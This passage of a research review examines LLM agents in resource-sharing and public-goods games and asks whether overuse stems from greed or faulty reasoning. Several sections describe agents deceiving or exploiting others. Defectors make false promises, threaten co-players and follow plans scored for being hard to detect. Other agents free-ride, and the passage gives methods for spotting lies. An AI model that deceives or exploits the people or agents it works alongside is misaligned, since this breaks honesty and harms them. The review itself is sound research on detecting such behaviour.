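A player that skips this sum may take 12 in good faith. A selfish player that does the sum can see that overfishing may leave it worse off. If it takes 11 every month while the other four take 10, it has about 63 fish when the pond runs out, compared with 120 after a year of taking 10 a month. Overfishing benefits such a player if the game is about to end, or if the others will cut back to save the pond. If they drop to 7.5 each, it can take 20 a month and finish the year with 240. Greed therefore leads to collapse mostly when the greedy player also misjudges the pond or its co-players, or cares little about later months.

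### The fishery, the pasture and the river

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) turned this problem into a test for language models called GovSim. Five agents running on the same model share a resource for up to 12 months. Depending on the scenario, they fish a lake, graze sheep on a common pasture, or own factories that pollute a river. All three scenarios use the same arithmetic as the pond, with a limit of 100 units.

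Each month the agents choose their harvests privately and at the same time. A moderator then announces who took what, and the agents discuss it before the stock regrows. If the stock falls below 5, it never recovers. The fishery prompt gives each agent the goal of optimising its own income "in the long run over many months". Emptying the lake early therefore goes against the agent's instructions as well as harming the group.

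Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times per scenario. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Eleven other models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

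Most of the eleven models at the bottom used up the resource in the first month, before the agents had a chance to talk.

### The case for a failure of reasoning

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of these collapses to an inability to work out how a harvest affects the group in the long term. The differences between scenarios support this explanation. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run but never sustained the pasture. The arithmetic is the same in both, so a fixed level of greed can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass. But Claude 3 Opus did better with the pasture than with the fishery, which doesn't fit that suggestion.

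They also gave the models 150 short problems on each of four skills and compared the scores with how long each model's groups survived.

| Skill | Share of the variation in survival time that it accounts for (R²) |
|---|---|
| Predicting what happens to the stock | 0.69 |
| Choosing a sustainable harvest alone | 0.92 |
| Calculating the sustainable limit when told that everyone takes the same amount | 0.76 |
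| Calculating the limit without being told what the others will do | 0.82 |

These correlations look strong, but 11 of the 16 models lasted less than two months on average, so the pattern depends heavily on the other five. The highest correlation, for the test of choosing a harvest, is the least useful for diagnosis because a greedy agent would fail that test as surely as a confused one. The calculation problems are better evidence because a greedy agent has no reason to get a sum wrong.

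A change to the prompt gave more direct evidence. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Moral philosophers call the habit of asking "What if everybody does that?" before acting universalisation. With the added sentence, groups survived four months longer on average. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B went from no successful runs to five out of five.

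The added sentence gave agents the sustainable limit, which they otherwise had to calculate. It could have worked by making them more considerate or by giving them the right number. GPT-4o's results support the second explanation. Its groups already preserved the lake in every run, but they were too cautious and caught only 71 tons per agent out of a possible 120. With the added sentence, they caught 117. Learning how much was safe to catch would lead them to fish more, which an appeal to restraint would hardly do.

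Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and found almost the same rise, from 71 to 116 tons. In another *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio (2026) compared several kinds of moral prompt. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones, and Silverio concluded that most of the benefit came from the numerical instructions.

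### Twenty tons each

GPT-4o-mini shows how a miscalculation can look like greed. In the reproduction by Curvo and colleagues, its five agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run by taking 20 tons each, an equal share of the whole stock. A fair-minded agent would choose this amount if it forgot that the lake needs some fish left to recover. An agent that only wanted as much as possible could have asked for all 100 tons. When the researchers added the sentence stating the limit, each agent took 10 tons and the lake lasted the full year.

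The agent's own explanation, however, suggests greed. In a group with four agents running on DeepSeek-V3, a GPT-4o-mini agent named Luke again caught 20 tons, and told the others he had thought it might help him "get ahead". But a co-player had just written that it understood Luke's wish to maximise his income, so Luke may have adopted the motive from that message. Text he wrote before choosing his catch would be better evidence of his motive than an explanation given after a complaint.

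Luke's group survived, as did every other group with the same mix of models. When the four co-players ran on GPT-4-turbo instead, no group lasted the year, and the groups survived 3.7 months on average, even though GPT-4-turbo on its own managed the lake perfectly. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents sometimes fished below the sustainable level to prevent a collapse, but the GPT-4-turbo groups evidently did not do this enough.

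One possible reason is that they kept to 10 tons after that figure had stopped being safe. The sustainable catch is a tenth of the current stock for each agent, so it falls when the stock does:

| Month | Stock at the start | Sustainable catch per agent | What the group takes | Stock after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 60 (one agent takes 20, the rest 10) | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 50 (10 each) | 60 |
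| 3 | 60 | 6 | 50 (10 each) | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 20 (all that is left) | 0 |

On this path the lake is empty in the fourth month, after the agents have caught an average of 36 tons each. The real groups averaged 32 tons per agent, which is close enough to make the explanation plausible, but the monthly records would have to confirm it. If each agent had caught only 6 tons in the month after Luke's mistake, the lake would have recovered to 100 tons.

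A simple count of overfishing would mislead an investigator here. GovSim counts every catch above the current limit as overuse, so from the second month onward it would count all five agents as offenders, including the four that were keeping to an agreement they thought was responsible.

### Results that complicate the diagnosis

Agents can also avoid a collapse without getting better at arithmetic. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house in which the agents had to remove rubbish before it made the place unlivable. The mathematical structure was the same, yet most of the models that had ruined the lake now lasted all 12 months. Even Llama-2-13B did, though it had emptied the lake in a month with the limit in its prompt. The researchers suggest that the agents were more averse to losses than attracted by gains. A simpler possibility is that removing too much rubbish only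 wastes effort, while catching too many fish destroys the stock.

It is similarly unclear whether conversation helps because agents negotiate or because it tells them the sustainable limit. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four models with a survival rate above 10 per cent, overuse rose by 22 per cent. They took this as evidence that negotiation matters, and a model judge classed 54 per cent of the agents' remarks as negotiation. But a remark such as "let's all stick to 10 tons" both proposes an agreement and gives the correct limit. The judge and a human reader also disagreed on 28 of 100 sampled remarks when using the finer categories behind the 54 per cent figure. Replacing the discussion with an announcement of the current limit would show how much of the benefit came from sharing that number.

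The researchers also noticed that agents who had taken more than the rest usually didn't mention it. Guilt would explain this silence, but so would a failure to notice that they had taken more.

### Newer models

Some findings from the reproductions suggest that the reasoning problem has eased. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely confirmed that bigger models did better, but found that models trained to reason step by step outperformed general ones of similar size. Older models benefited most from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. Silverio found that a 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource, which contradicts the earlier claim that only the largest models could.

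This fits the game's incentives, because an agent that looks further ahead will usually see that conserving the lake raises its own income. In public-goods games, foresight often brings no such reward, and in some of them reasoning models free-ride more than ordinary models.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a harsher fishery. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish per round to survive and could draw on savings if it caught less. An agent that could not cover a shortfall left the game permanently.

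In the standard version, the lake could yield 50 units a round and the group needed only 35. Even so, just 72.5 per cent of the 40 runs lasted 12 rounds, and 52.5 per cent did so without anyone starving. The 72.5 per cent is not comparable with GPT-4o's 53 per cent in the original study, which is an average over three scenarios. In the fishery alone, GPT-4o succeeded every time. Five of Rehm's eight models are the smaller or cheaper versions in their families, so these results show that overuse persists in such models but are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

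Overuse rose sharply with scarcity. When the lake's capacity gradually shrank to 65, only 20 per cent of runs lasted 12 rounds, and Rehm's overshoot measure rose from 20.8 to 59.8 per cent. A shrinking lake makes the calculation harder, because the safe catch keeps changing, but it also gives a frightened or selfish agent a stronger reason to take as much as it can.

Rehm also switched on extended reasoning, in a version where the capacity fell to 56 and the agents could vote on binding laws. Overshoot fell from 57.7 to 35.0 per cent. Better planning may have contributed, but all eleven groups that avoided starvation had expelled at least one member, and a group with fewer fishers catches less even if its members plan no better.

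### Apples in a grid world

An earlier study, *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024), found agents that seemed willing to cooperate but did not know how. Three agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played Commons Harvest, a game from Google DeepMind's Melting Pot collection, in which they moved around a grid and picked apples worth one point each. An apple was more likely to grow back if there were others nearby, and a tree picked bare could stay bare for good.

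The language-model agents shared the grid with two bots trained by trial and error, which harvested unsustainably and attacked players who came close. To do well, the agents had to leave the last apple on each tree and stop the bots, which they could immobilise for a while by zapping them with a beam. In some runs, the researchers told the agents whether to be cooperative.

Mosquera and colleagues concluded that the agents were inclined to cooperate, but that their actions showed no clear understanding of how to do so effectively in this environment. They considered this a limit of the agents' architecture and called for more robust designs. In this report's terms, they attributed the failure more to inability than to greed.

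Greed is harder to distinguish from lack of foresight in Commons Harvest than in GovSim. The bots could strip the trees whatever the other agents did, so the number of apples left at the end is a poor measure of an agent's restraint. An agent that zapped a bot was protecting the trees, though a reader skimming the log might call it aggressive. An agent told to cooperate might have refrained from zapping because it also considered zapping aggressive.

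The scaffold could also leave out relevant facts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reading the grid as a matrix of symbols, so the researchers described each object in words and gave its coordinates. To save processing, they initially passed on only the ten observations closest to the agent, and nearby grass could take up some of those ten. Before calling an agent greedy for eating the last apple on a tree, an investigator should check whether the prompt contained enough information for the agent to recognise that the apple was the last one.

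### Overuse on purpose

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison with groups in which one member overuses the resource deliberately. It puts one such agent into a GovSim group of four and gives it one of six patterns of behaviour: taking more than its share, making false promises, threatening others, punishing them, moving first to force worse terms on the rest, or hoarding out of fear that others will hoard.

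A language model first wrote several complete plans for the chosen behaviour, with a message and a harvest for every turn. Some plans also included a trigger, such as a stock level at which the agent would start hoarding. The researchers' software rejected plans that broke the rules and scored the rest:

score = (f + u + d + p) / 4,

where f is how well the plan fits the behaviour, u is the agent's gain, d is how hard the plan is to detect and p is how persuasive its messages are. The uncooperative agent followed the plan with the highest score, and another step revised the remaining turns as the conversation developed.

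One uncooperative agent was usually enough to make a group collapse early. When every member cooperated, groups of GPT-5-mini agents lasted 12 rounds in every run, with no excessive catches. With one uncooperative member, they lasted six rounds on average, and only 20 per cent of runs reached the end. GPT-4.1-mini groups had the same perfect record when everyone cooperated, but with one uncooperative member they averaged 5.2 rounds and no run reached the end. Mistral-7B groups lasted one round with or without an uncooperative member, so we can't tell from a game's length whether any agent meant to end it.

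Of the forms of defection, plain greed and first-mover behaviour destroyed the resource fastest. Groups with a strategic liar lasted longer, and groups with a punisher lasted longest, because the punisher acted only after someone else had taken too much. The researchers' combined measure of group health fell to about half its normal level when agents generated a plan without checking, scoring or revising it, and to 27 per cent when only the scoring step was added.

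These agents had scripts for what to say as well as what to take, so comparing their messages with their harvests may help distinguish planned defection from honest error. An agent that mistakenly believes 20 tons is safe has no reason to hide it and will probably recommend 20 tons to everyone, whereas a planned defector recommends 10 and takes 20. The defector may choose to start overharvesting after a period of good behaviour, and its messages will stay friendly throughout. When a co-player explains the correct limit, a mistaken agent should change its next harvest, but a defector may agree politely and change nothing.

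Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not compare their agents with mistaken ones, so this contrast still needs testing. They also prompted their agents to behave badly, and an agent that becomes greedy without instructions may be less organised. Agents that hoard out of fear complicate the diagnosis, because they take too much without being greedy or bad at arithmetic. The software also reproduced this hoarding least reliably, with 80 per cent accuracy in human checks compared with 100 per cent for the other five behaviours.

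### Telling the two causes apart

The most direct approach is to copy the game just before a harvest and ask the agent in the copy what the safe catch is, and what the stock will be in three months if everyone takes as much as the agent plans to take. The stock at the time of the question should not be 100 tons, because GovSim has been public since 2024 and a newer model may have learned that the safe catch at that level is 10 tons without being able to work out that it is 7 when the lake holds 70.

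| What the agent does | More likely cause |
|---|---|
| Gets the sum wrong and takes the amount its answer implies | Lack of foresight |
| Gets the sum right when asked, but stops overfishing only when the result is in its prompt | Lack of foresight in play, since it can do the sum but doesn't do it unprompted |
| Keeps to an agreed catch after the stock has fallen | Lack of foresight, in the form of an outdated rule |
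| Gets the sum right, recommends the safe catch to others and takes more itself | Greed |
| Takes more when the moderator stops announcing individual catches | Greed |

GovSim already has a setting that turns off the announcements of each agent's catch. Hiding the catches also removes information that an honest agent could use, so the investigator should still announce the total catch.

If an agent harvests less after a hint, this is weaker evidence of a lack of foresight than it seems, because an agent instructed to be selfish can respond to an explanation in the same way. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to established groups of GPT-4o agents and instructed it not to care whether any fish were left in the future. The average survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. Yet in one published run, the newcomer took a large harvest on arrival and then reduced it after the others had talked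 to it.

An agent may also copy the number in a hint without understanding it. To check for this, the investigator could state a limit that is too high, such as 14 tons when the lake can support 10. The agent is following the number if it takes 14, and has calculated the limit itself if it objects. The investigator could also give a hint with no limit in tons, saying only that the fish stock shrinks if the group takes more than half of it. An agent that lacked only that fact should then find the right catch for any size of stock.

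Many agents will probably show both greed and lack of foresight. It makes sense to correct the agent's calculation of its long-run income first, because an agent that wants to maximize that income usually has a selfish reason to conserve the lake once it sees the correct figures. If it still takes too much, the investigator can ask what it expects the others to do. An agent that answers "they will cut back to save the lake" understands the game well and is exploiting its co-players.

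## Free-riding in public-goods games

Stronger models did better in GovSim, where foresight favours restraint. In a single round of a public-goods game, however, a contribution returns less to its giver than the giver put in, so an agent that calculates its own payoff more accurately may contribute less. Several studies have found that models trained to reason at length before answering contribute less than ordinary models. It is less clear whether reasoning makes these models selfish or only makes them follow the immediate payoffs.

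### One round with seven players

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran a public-goods game with seven agents for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute to a shared pot. Software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally.

| What the agents do | A contributor ends with | A non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
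| All seven contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| Six contribute 20 and one keeps everything | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

An agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so it gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 while the others contribute. In a group of four with the same multiplier, it would gain 12.

The agents could also punish free-riders. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups, each with its own pot. Members of the first group saw what the others had contributed and could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing them. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. The second group had no such sanctions. The design follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people increasingly moved to the group with sanctions.

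Suppose all seven agents join that group and one keeps its tokens. If each of the six contributors spends one token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and ends up 2.6 worse off than if it had contributed. If only five punish it, the free-rider loses 15 and ends up 0.4 better off. Each contributor saves a token by leaving the punishment to the others, so agents can free-ride on punishment as well.

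The agents could not talk, and the software reshuffled their labels every round, so no agent could identify those that had free-ridden in earlier rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say their prompts did not suggest a goal, but the sample history in the appendix includes the agent's rank in each round. A free-rider outranks the contributors in its group until another agent punishes it, so the prompt may have encouraged competition.

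### What an average hides

The researchers tested seven models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. Each run used seven copies of the same model. The percentages for high and low contributions are shares of all decisions.

| Model | Average contribution | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less | Joined the group with sanctions | Earned per round | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
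| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | 100% | 46.8 | Rising |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% | 59% | 41.4 | Rising |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% | 98% | 45.7 | Rising |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 98% | 48.1 | Rising |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 70% | 37.0 | Oscillating |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 100% | 41.5 | Fixed |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43% | 43.7 | Fixed |
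| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% | 48% | 43.5 | Oscillating |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 28% | 39.8 | Declining |

The four models at the top are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. Most figures are averages of five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each because of cost.

On average, o1-preview and low-effort o3-mini contributed almost the same amount, but o3-mini stayed close to 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview swung between giving most of its tokens and giving few or none. To raise contributions, an investigator would have to change a fixed rule in o3-mini and find out what triggers the swings in o1-preview.

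The average for o1-mini reflects a collapse in contributions. Almost a quarter of its contributions were 15 tokens or more, but the group drifted towards zero. People's contributions also tend to fall over repeated rounds. An agent may contribute less because it has noticed that free-riding pays, or because the others have cut their contributions. A researcher can't tell these causes apart from a game among seven copies of o1-mini. If a single o1-mini agent still stopped contributing when grouped with six scripts that always gave 20 tokens, it could not be reacting to cuts by the others.

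Earnings are a poor guide to free-riding too, because punishment destroys tokens. A punishment token removes four in total, one from the giver and three from the recipient, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. So, on average,

earnings = 40 + 0.6 × contribution − 4 × punishment tokens given.

The 40 is the sum of the two allowances of 20. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that only the group with sanctions received the second allowance, but o1-mini's earnings would then be impossibly high, so every agent probably received it.

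High-effort o3-mini contributed more than it did at lower effort, and by this formula its contributions should have earned it 47.5 tokens per round. It earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The 10.5-token shortfall implies about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round, which cost the group more than its contributions had gained. Llama-3.3-70B likewise contributed five tokens more than GPT-4o but earned less. Even so, every model used more rewards than punishments, whereas the people in the 2006 experiment gave 1.66 punishments for each reward.

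### Sorting the stated reasons

The agents wrote a short reason for every decision. GPT-4o, acting as a model judge, assigned each reason to one or more of 15 categories, such as risk aversion, reputation and payoff maximisation. For contributions, the clearest differences between the rising and declining patterns were these:

| Reason given | Rising contributions | Declining contributions |
|---|---|---|
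| Contributing will encourage cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Self-interest or a Nash equilibrium calls for this choice | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| The agent can benefit from what others give | 0.1% | 28.3% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends less on general reasoning ability than on a prosocial way of thinking. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, because only o1-mini showed the declining pattern, so the comparison is between one model's vocabulary and that of four others. When a model contributes nothing and mentions free-riding in its reasons, it is also mostly restating its decision. Some of the published figures can't be right either, because they show risk aversion in 20.8 per cent of the declining group's reasons for contributing, but the broader category that contains it in only 6.3 per cent.

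Agents showing either pattern gave economic reasons for their choice of group 94.5 per cent of the time. Their reasoning differed instead on whether cooperation would increase their own payoff. In one example, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama-3.3-70B wrote that contributing all 20 would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff".

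Llama's claim is false if the pot is the only source of income, because an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 4.6. The claim could be true if contributing led other agents to send at least 15.4 more tokens in rewards, and Llama did mention rewards. But if Llama miscalculated, its generosity was based on a mistake, and a model that reasoned more carefully would contribute less without being more selfish.

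### Adding reasoning to the same model

Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini come from different companies and differ in far more than how long they reason. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They gave GPT-4o a four-player public-goods game in which each player had 100 points and could contribute all or nothing. The game doubled the pot and split it equally, so each 100-point contribution returned 50 points to the player who made it.

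GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write 15 reasoning steps first, it contributed in 33. Asking the model to review and revise its first answer also cut contributions by more than half. In one published example with five steps, the last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest.

Li and Shirado then compared five pairs of models, with 100 trials for each model in each game.

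| Pair | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning | Same model in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 | 93 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off and on | 64 | 0 | Yes |

The effect of reasoning differed greatly between the two models tested both with and without it. With reasoning, Qwen3-30B stopped contributing altogether, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contributions hardly changed.

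The order of the options complicates these results. The cooperative or punishing choice was always Option A in the public-goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and two punishment games. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in at least 96 per cent of trials in each game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in at least 92 per cent. Some of this apparent generosity may have been a preference for the first option, which reasoning then overrode. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work.

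The effect also appeared in a game without lettered options, so option position can't fully explain it. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. Qwen3-30B gave 50 points on average without thinking and 10 with thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average fell from 41 to 32. The partner makes no moves, so the risk of free-riding can't explain these drops.

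In their last experiment, Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o and o1 agents in groups of four that played ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mixture. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points in total, and all-o1 groups gained 740. These figures seem to exclude the points players could have kept, which would make the maximum 4,000. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their partners at first by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 slightly more, but cooperation settled below 50 per cent even in groups with two of each model. An evaluation of only a couple of rounds would have made o1 look like the better player.

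### When the pot pays only later

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* describes a public-goods game in which the group must contribute for a while before anyone gets a return. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B drifted towards free-riding and the group stagnated, while agents running on Llama3-8B kept contributing and reached the profitable stage. The paper presents Qwen as the stronger reasoner and Llama as the more intuitive model, and interprets the result as a failure of highly rational agents. But the study compared two different small models without turning reasoning on and off in either, so differences in their training could explain the result just as well.

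*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes games with linear incentives from those with a threshold, like the one Huynh and colleagues used. In a threshold game, a contribution is wasted if the group still falls short, so an agent may withhold it out of pessimism about the others rather than greed.

In *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, cooperation rose substantially and became more stable when agents exchanged specific, numerical commitments, while vague slogans helped only a little. This result fits pessimism about other agents better than deliberate free-riding, because a promise that others can check gives a doubtful agent a reason to contribute but gives none to an agent that plans to free-ride on the others' contributions.

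### Behind equal scores

Models with equal scores can respond differently to exploitation, so *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) varied the partner each model played against. It tested five small open models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two were ordinary models trained to follow instructions, and three were reasoning models.

In the main test, each agent played 30 rounds against scripted partners that chose at random, with odds that depended on the previous round. The generous scripts always cooperated after the agent had cooperated and sometimes forgave a defection. The extortionate ones never cooperated after a defection, and sometimes defected even when the agent had cooperated. Two measures summarise the agent's response:

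Δ_reg = cooperation rate with generous partners − cooperation rate with extortionate partners

ρ_drop = cooperation rate after both cooperated − cooperation rate after only the agent cooperated

A value near zero on the first measure means the agent treats both kinds of partner alike. A low or negative value on the second means the agent keeps cooperating after the partner has taken advantage of it.

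| Model | Type | Δ_reg | ρ_drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Jung and colleagues call the instruction-tuned models passively compliant because they rarely retaliated and a partner could exploit them. Llama-3.1-8B even cooperated more after its partner had failed to cooperate.

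Retaliation would not have raised the agent's score, however. With the published odds for the stronger extortionate script, an agent that always cooperates can expect about 55 points over 30 rounds, while one that always defects gets 30. The split is unfair, since the script gets about 113 points against the agent that always cooperates, but that agent would lose almost half its points by always defecting instead. These measures therefore show whether an agent responds to unfairness as people often do. Because the prompt told agents to maximise their own total score, an agent can score low on these measures while following its instructions.

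The evidence against the reasoning models is stronger because they defected even when it lowered their own scores. Against the more generous scripted partner, constant cooperation earns 90 points and constant defection about 69. Qwen3-8B often compared only the expected payoffs of the next round, where defecting always scores higher, and didn't consider how defecting would affect the partner's later moves.

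Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B's Δ_reg rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it now kept cooperating with generous partners. The rise from 0.29 to 0.80 in the paper's group table overstates Qwen's improvement, because the first figure averages three reasoning models and the second is Qwen's alone. The reminder did little for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen could evidently look ahead, but the original instruction to maximise the total was not enough to make it do so.

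In other *SODE* tests, the reasoning models appear more sociable. In single-round games with strangers, cooperation with high- and low-reputation partners differed by 53 percentage points for the reasoning models and 37 for the others. Telling agents that future partners would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points for the reasoning models and 4 for the others. When agents knew nothing about the partner, the reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. This last result contradicts the idea that reasoning suppresses an initial generosity, but it comes from only ten trials.

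The last test put five copies of a model into repeated pairings and recorded the round in which a copy first defected. When the researchers told 40 per cent of the copies to be forgiving and cooperative, cooperation rose by about 9 percentage points among the remaining reasoning agents but fell by about 10 points among the remaining instruction-tuned agents.

All these comparisons are between different models. Running Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, as Li and Shirado did with a larger model in the same family, would show how much of its behaviour comes from reasoning.

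### Selfishness or the payoffs as written

Only a few published comparisons change the amount of reasoning while keeping the model fixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a study of 25 models and 38 games, includes two of them. The figures in the table come from different games, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

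| Model | Change | Cooperation or contribution before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 written steps | 96% | 33% |
| Qwen3-30B | Thinking on | 64% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking on | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking on | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Thinking on | 39–40% | 39–40% |
| o3-mini | Low to high effort | 9.3 tokens | 12.6 tokens |

Two models changed a great deal, three barely changed, and o3-mini contributed more, although its high-effort result is from one run. Affonso's two comparisons may understate the effect, because the models still wrote visible text while deciding with thinking mode off, and may have done some reasoning there. Reasoning also cannot lower cooperation where models already refuse to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found such refusal in single-round dilemmas, both with and without reasoning.

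Results from newer models fit poorly with the claim that better reasoners cooperate less. In Affonso's cooperation games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent. Both played against the same range of scripts and models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 71.5 per cent, the highest rate in the study, but it faced only scripts, with one trial per condition. Its result is a counterexample to the idea that capable models are selfish. Affonso doesn't list it among the models tested in a thinking mode, so the result is little evidence of what happens when such a model thinks for longer.

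Following the payoffs can produce cooperation, as Gemini 3 Pro's results illustrate. It cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round, stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds, either because it valued cooperation for its own sake or because it did not take into account that defection in the last round would go unpunished. Affonso's design can't rule out the second explanation.

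Reasoning plausibly makes models give the payoffs more weight, and so cooperate less, because most of these games reward defection. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, and a model that looks for one will find its own earnings in the prompt. A stated goal can have just as large an effect. When Huynh and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own payoff mattered, its payments fell almost to zero.

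This explanation doesn't cover every case. Qwen3-8B was told to maximise the total but followed the payoffs of a single round, so it was misreading the game. In Yadav and colleagues' game, o3 was told to maximise the group's revenue but withheld free help, though it may have misunderstood the rules. Both cases show that a reasoning model can depart from its instructions, but neither proves that the model was selfish.

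A direct test would run one model with thinking off and on in a single-round, four-player game, varying the goal and the multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, each contributed token returns 1.25 tokens to its giver, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. An agent that still contributes nothing is repeating the textbook answer without checking the numbers.

| Version of the game | Follows the stated goal | Selfish whatever the goal | Repeats the textbook answer |
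|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 1.6, maximise your own tokens | Gives nothing | Gives nothing | Gives nothing |
| Multiplier 1.6, maximise the group's tokens | Gives everything | Gives nothing | Gives nothing |
| Multiplier 5, maximise your own tokens | Gives everything | Gives everything | Gives nothing |

The published experiments mostly resemble the first row, where all three kinds of agent behave alike. If turning on thinking lowers contributions in that row and raises them in the other two, reasoning has made the model better at pursuing the goal it was given. If contributions fall in the first and second rows but not in the third, the charge of selfishness is correct.

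## Comparing what agents say with what they do

The agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public-goods game had no way to talk, so they could free-ride but could not break a promise. When agents can talk, an investigator can compare what they say with what they do. Contestants in the Concordia Contest often saw agents say one thing and do another, though nobody counted how often. To count these mismatches, an investigator has to specify which statement to compare with which fact.

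| Comparison | Record needed | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Promise with action | The public statement, and the move the game carried out | A lie, a change of mind, or a promise the agent had no means of keeping |
| Private plan with action | A plan written before the agent speaks or moves | A change of mind, or an error in the scaffold |
| Prediction of the partner with action | A prediction made before the move, and the payoffs | The agent does not use what it knows |
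| Reported result with actual result | The agent's report, and an independent record of what happened | A false claim, or an honest mistake |

The order of the records matters. A plan written after an announcement can't show that the agent was lying when it made the announcement, and a prediction requested after a move may only be a justification for that move.

### Counting broken promises

Suppose a player in the pond example writes a private plan each month, announces a catch and then fishes. These records are invented.

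| Month | Private plan | Announced | Caught | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Promise kept |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 18 | Lie planned in advance |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 18 | Change of mind |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | 10 | Planned lie, not carried out |
| 5 | 18 | 10 | 14 | Promise broken, but not as planned |
| 6 | 10 | Nothing | 18 | No promise to break |
| 7 | 18 | 18 | 18 | Overfishing, honestly announced |
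| 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | Took less than announced |

The rate of broken promises is

broken promises / promises made.

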